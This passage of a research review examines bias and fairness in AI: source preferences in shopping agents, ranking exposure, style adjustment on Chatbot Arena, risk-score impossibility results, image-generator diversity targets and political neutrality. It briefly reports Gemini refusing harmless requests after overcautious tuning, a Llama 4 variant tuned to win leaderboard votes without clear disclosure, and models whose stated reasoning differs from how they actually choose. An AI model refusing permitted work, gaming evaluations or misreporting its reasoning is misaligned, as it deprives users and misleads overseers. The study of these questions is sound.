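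Song and colleagues also paired items that met the same requirements except for one, which only the better item met. They counted how often the agent picked the worse item, using only cases where it picked exactly one of the two. The table gives medians across models and kinds of search.

| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | Worse item wins |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
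| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

If sources made no difference, the 68% and the 2% would be about the same. But some of the 68% may reflect good judgement. In the shopping searches, the common sources that most models avoided were YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Yahoo and Instagram, none of which is mainly a shop. A Pinterest page can show a rug of the right size, colour and material without offering it for sale. The checking model also had only titles and excerpts, so an item could fail a requirement because its excerpt left out a detail.

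Comparing preferred sources with neutral ones removes much of the problem with social media sites. In those shopping comparisons, the worse item won 27 to 42% of the time when it came from the preferred source, depending on the model. For every model, this was 3 to 24 points higher than the rate between two neutral sources. A favoured name therefore does affect the choice, but by considerably less than the gap between 68% and 2%.

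### Hiding and swapping the names

Two items that meet the same requirements can still differ in other ways, such as how clearly the excerpt describes them. To test whether the source's name itself matters, Song and colleagues hid all names and web addresses from 11 of the models and then restored them. Restoring them raised the scores of preferred sources by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of avoided sources by 5.9. The web address alone accounted for most of the change.

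The researchers also showed agents two items that met the same requirements, one from a preferred source and one from an avoided source, and swapped their web addresses without changing the text. If the address had no effect, agents would choose each address half the time. They chose the preferred address 60 to 82% of the time in shopping, 51 to 62% for hotels and 54 to 61% for papers. Like the false status data that Jinadu and colleagues attached to papers, the swap shows that models use the label, but not that using it is a mistake, since a buyer can learn from a genuine Walmart address who will handle the delivery.

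The sources that models preferred also tended to offer better items. Among the 20 most common sources for each model, the correlation between a source's preference score and the average share of requirements its items met was 0.78 in shopping, 0.60 for hotels and 0.68 for papers. A model could have learned from such a pattern to associate certain names with good results, and then favoured those names even when the items were equally good.

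Song and colleagues tested this explanation by using Direct Preference Optimization to train three small models on pairs of products labelled with invented shop names. When one shop's name accompanied the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop in 70 to 75% of pairs where both products met the same requirements. They chose it 25 to 29% of the time when its name had accompanied the better product in 20% of the training pairs, and close to 50% of the time when the split had been even.

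The same method worked on real shops. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress in 54–63% of equal pairs. Balanced training brought this to 50–52%, and training in which Amazon usually had the worse product lowered it to 18–25%. A developer can therefore move the preference to almost any level and has to pick one. An even split seems natural for pairs that are equal in every respect, but if Amazon's products are better on average, balanced training teaches the model to ignore a true pattern, which makes its recommendations worse when a listing is incomplete.

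Incomplete listings explained part of the preference. When a request set a price limit and neither listing gave a price, agents sometimes reasoned that the preferred shop was usually cheap. One agent chose a Walmart shirt over an eBay shirt because it assumed Walmart's prices were probably under $50. The researchers tried three remedies on pairs of products that met the same requirements: adding the same acceptable price to both listings, telling the agent that the web address was unrelated to price, and telling it that the avoided shop was usually cheap. The table shows how often each model chose the item from the preferred shop.

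| Model | No remedy | Same price shown | Told address is unrelated to price | Told the avoided shop is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

If beliefs about price were the only reason for the preference, showing the price should have removed it. It nearly did for Tulu, but Qwen still chose the preferred shop 94% of the time. The remaining preference might come from beliefs about delivery and returns, other differences between the listings, or habit, and the experiment cannot separate these. Telling the agent that the avoided shop is cheap had a larger effect on three of the five models. However, this replaces one unchecked assumption with another, and somebody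 has to know beforehand which shop the model avoids.

### Which preferences are rational?

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at whether models' preferences follow the reliability of the source. The study tested 12 older and mostly small models, including GPT-4.1 mini. Each model had to pick the better of two news stories, papers or product descriptions that had the same meaning but different source names.

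Some of the preferences matched the sources' expertise. Models chose the paper labelled with the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was medicine, but only 19% of the time when it was computer vision. They chose Best Buy, an electronics retailer, in 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. A person who knew these sources would probably choose similarly.

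Khan and colleagues then replaced the names with credentials. They counted it as rational to favour sources with more followers on social media, older sources, or journals with a higher H5-index, which is the h-index of a journal's papers from the past five years. Models consistently favoured a higher H5-index. They were inconsistent about followers, and some favoured sources with fewer. GPT-4.1 mini seemed to favour fewer followers when asked directly about sources and more followers when it chose between articles. Models also responded differently to a source's age depending on whether it was given in years or as a founding year.

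Some of these oddities are clearer evidence of bias than others. Follower counts measure popularity, so discounting them is irrational only if popular sources are more reliable, which is debatable for news. But an age and a founding year state the same fact, and no standard of good judgement would justify treating them differently. The same is true of a source's name and its account name on X, yet GPT-4.1 nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons under the former and 53% under the latter.

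Khan and colleagues could not explain where the preferences come from. The models' rankings did not match how often each outlet's name appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. CNN and the BBC ranked high despite low counts, while Fox News ranked low despite high counts.

In a more realistic test, the models chose among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles from the website AllSides about 3,855 news events. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers put those outlets' names on right-leaning articles, the models often chose those articles. Instructing the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes made the skew worse.

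Instructions worked better when they named a goal. In a separate test with Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1 nano chose the cheapest offer 48% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to focus on price. An instruction not to be biased doesn't specify what an unbiased choice would be.

### Worse items and ties

If an agent passed over the better of two jackets because of the shop's name, and the shop's record gave no reason for doubt, nearly everyone would call it an error, because the user did not get the features they asked for. Developers can work on this without settling any dispute about fairness, for instance by having the agent check a product against each requirement before it sees which shop is selling it. Some cases will remain hard to judge, because a shop's reputation can outweigh a missing feature, but better information about shops and products would resolve many of them.

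Ties are different because the user loses nothing whichever option the agent picks, as when Walmart and Target offer equally good jackets at the same price, with the same delivery and returns. The choice still matters to the sellers, and might matter to anyone who worries about competition. As with two equally good papers, people could agree on every fact and still want different things, such as a random pick or a preference for small shops over chains. People disagree more deeply about news, since they also dispute which of two articles is better and whether a balanced selection would give equal space to left, centre and right. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether source preferences are desirable, and say these preferences could help users find good sources or hinder unbiased discovery.

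### Three rules for dividing attention

Even when two items in a ranked list are nearly tied, the higher one gets clearly more attention, because most people look at the top. An item's exposure is the share of attention it receives because of its position. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, calculate it by weighting each position by the attention it gets, then averaging the item's weight over the rankings that a system shows. A common weight is 1/log₂(1 + rank), which gives 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third.

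They illustrate the problem with six applicants for a software job. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by score puts all the men above all the women. The average scores differ by only 0.03, but by these weights the women get about 45% less exposure. (The paper's introduction gives 30%, which does not fit its own formula.)

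A simpler case with two items shows what different rules would do. Item A has a merit of 0.51 and item B has 0.49, and the attention weights are 1 and 0.63. The usual rule is to sort by relevance, which always puts A first. A second rule gives items exposure in proportion to their merit, and a third gives them equal exposure. No single list can satisfy either of the last two, so the system has to alternate. If A leads with probability p, its exposure is

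p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0.63 = 0.63 + 0.37p.

The two positions together provide 1.63 units of attention. Dividing this in proportion to merit gives A 51%, or about 0.83, so p must be about 0.54. Equal exposure gives each item 0.815, so p is 0.5.

| Rule | A leads | A's share of attention | Value to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by relevance | 100% | 61% | 0.819 |
| Exposure in proportion to merit | 54% | 51% | 0.815 |
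| Equal exposure | 50% | 50% | 0.815 |

The last column is the sum of each item's merit times the attention it gets. In this example, users lose less than half a percent under either alternative, while B's share of attention rises from 39% to about half. The choice matters even more for an agent that recommends a single item, because the attention weights are then 1 and 0. Sorting would give A every recommendation, while the proportional rule would give it 51%.

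Users lose more as the difference in merit grows. If A had a merit of 0.9 and B had 0.1, equal exposure would reduce the value to users by 15%. Making exposure exactly proportional to merit would be impossible, because A cannot get more than 61% of the attention even if it is always first. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) describes a looser rule that Singh and Joachims proposed later, under which the better item must not get more exposure per unit of merit than the worse one. Always putting A first satisfies this rule when the merits are 0.9 and 0.1, but violates it when they are 0.51 and 0.49.

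Each rule has a plausible defence. Sorting by relevance serves the person searching, who may feel that they owe the items no attention. Singh and Joachims accept this argument for books in a library but not for people applying for a job. They offer their method as a framework that can enforce several rules, and do not claim that any one of them is correct.

In *Equity of Attention*, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) argue that ranked items should receive attention in proportion to their relevance. They treat attention as a resource like income, to be shared according to what each person contributes, and they call this a normative claim. Their system tracks the attention and relevance each item has accumulated, and moves items that have received too little attention for their relevance up the next list. An operator limits how much the quality of any list may suffer. But Biega and colleagues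 would prefer equal attention in some situations, such as a list of election candidates, or a ranking that people suspect of bias and cannot confidently correct.

That last exception matters because proportional exposure is only as fair as the measure of merit. In the job example, a score of 0.77 means that 77% of employers consider the applicant relevant. Singh and Joachims acknowledge in a footnote that the gap between the men and the women could come from 3% of employers being prejudiced. A proportional rule would then give the women less exposure because of that prejudice. Scores based on clicks have a similar weakness, since people click on what they have already seen. Researchers disagree, though, about when popularity counts as a bias.

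The attention weights are uncertain too. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) notes that a visually prominent item can draw more attention than its position would predict. If B had a striking photograph, the calculated 54% would be wrong. Researchers can measure attention better by tracking where people look, and merit better by asking employers to judge applications without names. But even with perfect measurements, they would still have to choose among the three rules.

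### Style on a chatbot leaderboard

People sometimes disagree about what a measure of merit should include. Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) is a public leaderboard that shows users two answers to their question from unnamed models and asks which is better. It turns the votes into scores with a Bradley–Terry model. Critics suspected that voters were rewarding long, neatly formatted answers. In August 2024, LMSYS, the group that ran the leaderboard, published an adjustment for this in *Does style matter?*

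The adjustment adds style to the calculation as if it were another competitor. The probability that the left-hand answer wins becomes

σ(β_left − β_right + γ · z),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability, and the β terms are the models' scores. The vector z holds the differences between the two answers in length and in their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The coefficients γ show how much each of these sways voters. Each difference is relative to the total for both answers, so 40 tokens against 20 counts for far more than 520 against 500. A computer then finds the values of β and γ that best fit the votes, and the new β becomes the model's score.

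Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headings and bold text. One unit of extra length on the normalised scale would give the longer of two otherwise equal answers about 56% of the votes. The adjustment changed some ranks substantially.

| Model | Rank on all prompts | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
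| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

LMSYS introduced the adjusted ranking alongside the original. By 28 October 2026 it was the default view for text models, according to the independent tracker LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. The leaderboard's operators have also extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

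The case for adjusting for style is that it is a confounder, meaning that it affects votes without making an answer better. Developers have an incentive to exploit this, because adding headings and cheerful phrases may be easier than making answers more accurate. In April 2025 LMArena said that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised "to optimize for human preference" without making this clear enough (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

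The opposing view is that style is part of what voters value. A clear layout helps people find what they need, and a longer answer may be longer because it explains more. LMSYS concedes much of this, writing that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation and that the adjustment could remove real quality. For example, a model that reasons step by step may write longer answers and get more of them right, and the regression would attribute some of that success to length. Arena gives a similar warning about tone, since positive answers may also tend to be better.

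Other corrections to the same leaderboard are much less controversial. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported that voters in one type of comparison were favouring the answer on the left, and the operators added a term to the regression to remove the effect. This correction uses the same mathematics as the one for style, but nobody thinks an answer is better because it is on the left.

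LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, which would help with the statistical problem. Researchers could show voters the same answer with and without bullet points, and might find that the version with bullet points wins 55% of the votes. People using the leaderboard to find a chatbot they will enjoy reading would want to keep those extra votes in the score, while people who want to know which model is most often right would want them removed.

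## The case for choosing a standard and correcting to it

When the standard is contested, the most direct response is for the developer to pick one, defend it in public, and correct the model until it complies. The main argument for doing so is that leaving the model alone does not avoid the choice. An image generator asked for "a doctor" produces a picture of a particular person, and over millions of requests those pictures show some mix of skin tones and genders, whether or not the developer set a target. *Imagen 3* (2024), the technical report on the successor to Google's Imagen 2, reports that when Google tested Imagen 2 on 140 professions, 71% of the images showed people with the lightest skin tones, and 30% of the people whose gender was clear looked female.

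*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of two later image generators, calls such output "a normative statement about what constitutes a 'default' person". That is a little strong, because the output may not have been intended as a statement, but pictures can influence people regardless of intent. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, cite user studies in which images changed people's beliefs about how common different groups are in the real world.

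A second argument is that publishing a target makes a developer accountable, because outsiders can dispute the target and check whether the model meets it. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built an image tool on this principle. It records the target proportions for each request, generates pictures to match them, and measures the results. They do not claim to find the correct target, and they accept that someone could choose a biased one.

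Both arguments are reasons to choose a standard openly, but they apply equally to any standard. A developer still has to pick one, either by arguing about which is right or by using a public procedure that people accept as fair.

### What a measured difference means

Arguments about targets often depend on how people interpret a gap between groups. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) uses the example of college admissions. A college wants to judge qualities it cannot observe, such as potential and diligence, so it relies on test scores and school grades. People with the worldview "what you see is what you get" believe these measurements reflect the real qualities closely enough. Others believe the measurements distort some groups more than others, perhaps because the exam questions suit one culture better. They usually also assume that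 "we're all equal", meaning that the groups have about the same real abilities.

Each worldview gives a different target. Imagine 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B competing for 60 places at a college. Of the 60 highest scorers, 40 are from A and 20 are from B. If the scores are accurate, the college should admit those 60 people. If the groups are equally able and the scores are distorted, it should admit the top 30 from each. A college that distrusted accurate scores would turn away ten people from A in favour of ten weaker applicants from B, while trusting distorted scores would lead it to reject ten stronger applicants from B. Friedler and colleagues show more generally that a rule suited to one worldview is unfair or discriminatory under the other.

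Research can settle part of this dispute. The college could check whether students from A and B with the same scores go on to do equally well. Friedler and colleagues cite evidence that verbal questions in the SAT, an American admissions test, worked differently for African-American students. But they also allow another reading of "we're all equal". The groups may really differ by the time they apply, because some children went to bad schools. The college may still decide to treat the groups as equal because applicants could not control the cause. Friedler and colleagues use a single assumption for both readings because the mathematics is the same.

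In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) argue that anyone who wants to justify equal shares morally has to distinguish "measurement bias", which makes a test misreport people's abilities, from "life's bias", which stops people from developing the potential they were born with. A better test would reduce measurement bias. But if applicants from B know less mathematics because their schools had no mathematics teacher, even a perfect test would record the gap, and whether the college should make up for it depends on what college places are for. Hertweck and colleagues also offer counterexamples to the idea that equal shares are right exactly when a gap comes from injustice or bad measurement, so even a complete history of the gap would not settle which target to choose.

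### Why one system cannot pass every test

Some standards are incompatible even when people agree on the facts. The best-known case is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, which made the program, replied that a high-risk label meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both claims were correct, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that if a label means the same chance of reoffending in two groups that reoffend at different rates, the tool's error rates must differ between them.

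An invented tool shows why. It assesses two groups of 100 people and correctly flags 80% of the reoffenders in each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, and do not reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| Chance that a flagged person reoffends | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that the tool flags a person who does not reoffend | 20% | 5% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in either group, yet people in A who do not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged as those in B. The tool could equalise this error rate at 20% by flagging 12 more people in B who do not reoffend. A flag would then mean an 80% chance of reoffending in A but only 50% in B, so a judge would have reason to treat the same flag differently depending on the defendant's group.

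Chouldechova's formula connects the quantities:

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags, and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom it does not flag. PPV is the chance that a flagged person reoffends, and p is the share of the group who reoffend. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, only p/(1 − p) can differ. This ratio is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so the false positive rate is four times as high for A. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal PPV and FNR, those rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

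Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions: a score of 70% means a 70% chance of reoffending in every group, the average score among people who reoffend is the same in every group, and so is the average among people who don't. All three can hold only if the scores predict perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Slightly weaker versions of the conditions can hold together only if the data come close to one of those two cases. The theorem also applies to human judges, so a court could not avoid the conflict by dropping the software.

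How serious the conflict looks depends partly on one's worldview, because "reoffending" here usually means a new arrest. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) considers the case where one group is much more likely to be arrested for the same crime. Arrest records then exaggerate that group's reoffending rate, and usually nobody can measure the true rate. Someone who believes the true rates are equal can therefore say that the groups meet one of Kleinberg's exceptions, and attribute the apparent conflict to the arrest records.

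These proofs give developers a reason to choose a standard and explain it, since trying to satisfy everyone will fail. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend any one of the conditions, and Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

### Equal shares or workforce shares

These theorems are about predictions, so they don't apply directly to a generated picture of a doctor. For image generators, the choice is between showing groups in equal shares and matching their shares of the workforce, as it is when language models write stories about nurses. Smith and colleagues reviewed research on image generators from 2022 to 2025 and found both targets in wide use, with the real-world figures often coming from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

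The two worldviews fit this dispute only loosely, because people disagree about whether pictures should show the workforce as it is, and hardly anyone thinks the Bureau has miscounted women engineers. Supporters of workforce shares can argue that pictures teach people about the world, and that an even split would mislead them about who does a job. Supporters of equal shares can reply that a request for "a doctor" is not a request for statistics, and that the present workforce is partly the result of old barriers. Google seems closer to the second position, since the *Imagen 3* report says the model's images should reflect that "anyone can be a doctor or a nurse".

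Smith and colleagues complain that researchers leave their targets "largely undefended", adopting a 50/50 split or labour statistics as if the choice were obvious. They ask researchers to explain why they chose a target and what they gave up by choosing it. The request seems modest, particularly because both targets involve further choices. Workforce shares depend on the country, and Nizam and Davis let users choose between American and worldwide figures. They also found that labour statistics classify people by race or ethnicity, while software can measure only skin tone in a picture. Matching one does not guarantee matching the other, so for workforce targets they could report only whether skin tones moved in the expected direction.

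What counts as an equal share depends on how one groups people. Google sorts skin tones on the ten-point Monk scale into four bins (1–3, 4–6, 7–8 and 9–10). Equal shares for the four bins would put 25% of people in the lightest bin, while equal shares for the ten tones would put 30% there. Raising the share of women to half could also leave other imbalances unchanged. In Imagen 3's pictures of professions, 86% of the people who looked female also looked under 35, compared with 60% of those who looked male.

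A target also needs a pass mark, which states how far from the target a result can be and still count as meeting it. Smith and colleagues call having a target "target fairness" and having both a target and a pass mark "threshold fairness", and they found many more studies with a target than with a pass mark. One study they cite compared generators' output for 43 occupations with US workforce figures and found that only eight came within 5%. With that margin as the pass mark, the generators clearly failed. Without a pass mark, a team could shrink a gap from 30 points to 20 and claim to have achieved fairness.

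The pass mark also has to allow for chance. A generator that shows women exactly half the time in the long run can still fail a test that requires a share between 45% and 55%. It would fail about 27% of the time in tests of 100 images, but only roughly once in 700 tests of 1,000 images. A developer can use statistics to choose how many images to generate, but someone still has to decide whether 45% is close enough to half.

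### How Google's correction of Gemini overshot

In early February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot, using Imagen 2. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures that were plainly wrong. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) mentions racially diverse Vikings and Nazi German soldiers, and female popes. On 22 February, just after Google paused the feature, Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics including Elon Musk had called the company "woke".

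The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may not want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as requests for people in a particular historical setting. The model had also become far too cautious over time and refused some harmless requests. Google stopped the feature from generating any images of people while it worked on both problems.

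Images of people began to return six months later. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) dates the announcement to 28 August. Gemini had moved to Imagen 3, and paying subscribers got access first, in English. Google said in its announcement, *New in Gemini*, that it had made technical improvements, improved its sets of test prompts, run adversarial tests, and adopted "clear product principles". It did not publish target shares, but the *Imagen 3* report gives measurements for the underlying models.

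| | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lightest skin tones, pictures of professions | 71% | 59% |
| People who looked female, pictures of professions | 30% | 36% |
| General requests for people that produced only one gender | 50% | 15% |

Google's testers also looked for mismatches in requests about historically defined groups and reported that the model did what users would expect. Google presents the changes in the table as improvements, which implies that it wanted more women and more people with darker skin than Imagen 2 produced. But it doesn't say how many more, so a reader can't tell whether 36% met its aim.

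Almost everyone agrees that a picture of a historical group should look like that group, and Gemini's worst pictures broke that standard. They provide little evidence about what mix of people a request for football players should produce. Supporters of public standards could even cite the episode in their favour, because if Google had published a rule saying which requests should show a range of people and which should not, outsiders might have noticed the missing cases before the launch. Testing for too much diversity as well as too little would also have helped. *Beyond Overcorrection* introduces a benchmark, DivBench, that penalises a generator for either.

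A sceptic would answer that nobody can list every exception in advance. Popes and Vikings are easy to think of afterwards, but if a system responds to any request, users will keep raising cases that its developers did not foresee.

### One standard for many uses

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that a general-purpose language model cannot meet even one demanding measure of fairness across all its uses. A tool that predicts reoffending usually serves one area with a known population its makers can check it against, but a chatbot has no such population. Anthis and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no useful model can treat groups fairly under every possible mix of data.

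The right treatment of a characteristic also changes with the task. A bank may want a model to ignore gender when it assesses a loan. Someone who wants help with an email about tension between men and women at work needs the same model to take gender into account, and a doctor may need it to consider pregnancy. Training the model to remove information about gender for the bank could make these other answers worse. The right treatment can be unclear even for a single search term. Anthis and colleagues describe it as an open question whether results for "CEO" should show equal numbers of men and women or match the proportions among CEOs where the user lives.

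Their conclusion is less pessimistic than their title suggests. They recommend evaluating models in specific contexts, and they acknowledge that their argument is not a mathematical proof and does not measure how far a model could partly satisfy a standard. A developer could therefore defend one standard for loans and another for pictures of doctors. But covering three characteristics for 100 occupations in 50 countries would take 15,000 targets, and no company will defend each one in public. A developer would have to publish general rules and apply them to new cases, and Gemini went wrong when applying general rules in this way.

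Anthis and colleagues suggest that models might eventually follow a broad instruction to apply whatever kind of fairness suits the context. This would avoid the need for a separate standard in each context, though they warn that a model could reinforce its own blind spots. The model would also be choosing the standard, so the developer would no longer have a specific one to defend.

*From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (Dunivin, Han and Bollenbacher, 2026) raises a related objection, that much work on bias treats identity as something to remove from a model's judgement, although a good answer sometimes depends on it. One example is a model that helps interpret a child's behaviour. Gender influences how children express distress and how readily adults suspect autism or ADHD, so a model that ignored gender could repeat the mistakes clinicians have made for decades. Another is an email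 making a counteroffer, where how direct to be may differ between Japan, Iran and Italy.

This is a strong objection to a rule that models should always ignore identity. It has less force against a target for pictures of doctors, where the user has given no information about the person and the picture must show someone. Dunivin and colleagues also propose their own standard, which they call "bias negotiation", for how a model reasons rather than what proportions it produces. A model should consider which identities might matter, say which ones it is relying on and why, ask about missing context, and express its uncertainty.

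Dunivin and colleagues' evidence that models can negotiate bias is weaker than the argument for it. They interviewed several public chatbots and analysed the conversations. Some models weighed the usefulness of group knowledge against the risk of harm, while others avoided hard trade-offs or fell back on general talk about fairness. Versions of Claude 3 at first resisted considering identity at all. But a chatbot's description of its judgement is a poor guide to how it judges. Jinadu and colleagues found that models stopped mentioning prestige but continued to favour it. Dunivin and colleagues also say that fixed benchmarks alone cannot validate bias negotiation, so a developer who adopted this approach would find it harder to publish a pass mark and show that a model had met it.

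### Asking the public

People who disagree about an outcome may still accept a fair way of deciding it, as voters accept an election their side has lost. The philosopher Iason Gabriel applies this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He argues that the task is to find a way of selecting principles that suits a world where reasonable people hold different values, rather than to identify the true moral theory and build it into machines. A fair procedure would give no party an arbitrary advantage. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds that agreement on principles has real value only if it follows deep and inclusive discussion, because its legitimacy depends on people's right to discuss and influence the result.

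Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried this with the AI company Anthropic in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They asked 1,002 US adults what rules an AI chatbot should follow. Participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote on one another's statements, and could add their own after voting on 30. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements they considered irrelevant or offensive, which left 275.

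They did not simply keep the most popular statements. An algorithm sorted participants into groups according to how they voted, and it found two. The score of a statement s was the product of the rates at which the groups agreed with it:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) · P(agree | group B, s)

GAC stands for group-aware consensus. A statement scores 0.74 if 86% of each group supports it. It scores only 0.38 if 95% of group A and 40% of group B support it, even though that would be about 77% of all participants if A were twice the size of B. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution (list of principles) that Anthropic had written for its Claude models. This put the cut-off at about 0.72. They then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's.

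The model with the public's constitution showed less bias than the other model on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, a test of whether models rely on stereotypes when they answer questions about people. It did equally well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics it more often reframed the matter positively instead of refusing to answer. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the model did what the public wanted. BBQ measures bias against a standard the participants did not choose, under which a model should decline to guess when a question lacks the necessary information. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution. According to *C3AI* (2025), researchers had yet to investigate how far a model trained this way follows any specific principle.

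One objection is that 1,002 Americans cannot speak for everyone who uses a chatbot. Huang and colleagues agree that anyone who runs such a process must say which public it represents. Their sample matched US adults by age, gender, income and region, but the recruiting company's tools did not let them match on race. They also excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilot studies without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023, 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so the filter may have removed many people whom the technology will still affect.

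*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves "a kind of rule by the majority". The scoring rule only partly prevents this. A minority that votes distinctively enough to form its own group can block a statement, as group B does in the example above, but a minority spread across both groups can't. If 5% of each group rejected a statement that everyone else accepted, it would score 0.90 and easily enter the constitution, however much it harmed that 5%.

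The procedure has a more serious limitation when the standard is contested. Suppose most of group A wanted image generators to show equal numbers of male and female nurses, and most of group B wanted the numbers to match the workforce. If 90% of A and 15% of B supported equal numbers, that proposal would score 0.14. The workforce proposal would score no higher, and the constitution would contain neither. The rule selects what both groups already accept, such as a ban on racist and sexist remarks. It finds common ground well, but someone else would still have to choose the proportion of male and female nurses.

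Another method produces a numerical target for questions that divide people. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) simulated a citizens' assembly, a body of ordinary people chosen to resemble the population. A language model played the citizens, using profiles with age, gender, occupation and other details drawn from census data. The citizens voted between two outcomes on each question, and the share of votes for an outcome became the target for another model's preferences. If 70 of 100 profiles preferred the first outcome, the target was 0.7. The researchers then trained the model toward these targets and reported that this reduced its political bias, including in situations not covered in training.

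No real people took part in this assembly, though, so it lacks what made the procedure attractive. The people whom the model simulated had no say, not even the chance to persuade others that the losers of a real vote have had, and they may not know that the vote took place. The simulated citizens also voted without discussing the question, although discussion is the main activity of a real assembly. And if the model's simulation of, say, a 60-year-old farmer is biased, the target will contain the same bias. Researchers could check for this by asking real farmers the same questions.

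A real assembly could avoid these problems, but it would cost much more. Its members could vote directly on what share of the nurses in pictures should be men. They would also need to decide how to act on a divided vote. If 70% favoured equal numbers of men and women and 30% favoured matching the workforce, the developer could adopt the majority's choice or settle on a figure between the two.

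## The case for a default that can be overridden

A developer who cannot defend one set of proportions to everybody might instead choose a default that most parties can live with, and let users, or the businesses that build products on the model, override it. The model has to do something when nobody has asked for anything in particular, but that behaviour need not suit everyone if people who dislike it can change it.

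In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) argues that a widely used system needs a reasonable general rule as a default, because no designer can decide the right stance on every controversial question in advance.

Political slant is a good test of the idea because OpenAI and Anthropic have both published how their models should handle political questions by default and have measured whether the models do so.

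### Why no answer is completely neutral

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no system can fully achieve it. Every answer to a political question takes a position, even a moderate answer. Silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality puts values such as tolerance and civility ahead of others. Training also makes neutrality harder, because models learn from slanted text and from human raters with their own opinions. Models' answers are also partly random, so a model balanced on average can still give a particular user a one-sided answer.

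How much these arguments prove depends on whether neutrality is supposed to apply to procedure, aim or effect, a distinction that *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) takes from the political philosopher John Rawls. Roughly, a policy is neutral in procedure if its justification appeals to no contested view of how to live, neutral in aim if nobody intends it to favour such a view, and neutral in effect if no such view gains from it. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was plainly impossible, because schools and similar institutions shape what people believe whatever anyone intends. A chatbot that millions of people consult about politics is surely in the same position.

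Neutrality of aim looks more achievable. Fisher and colleagues object that nobody can fully discern a decision-maker's intent, but if a company publishes its instructions to a model, outsiders can at least check those. Fisher and colleagues do accept that a neutral justification may be possible among people who already share values such as tolerance.

### Eight approximations

Since full neutrality is out of reach, Fisher and colleagues suggest eight ways to approximate it.

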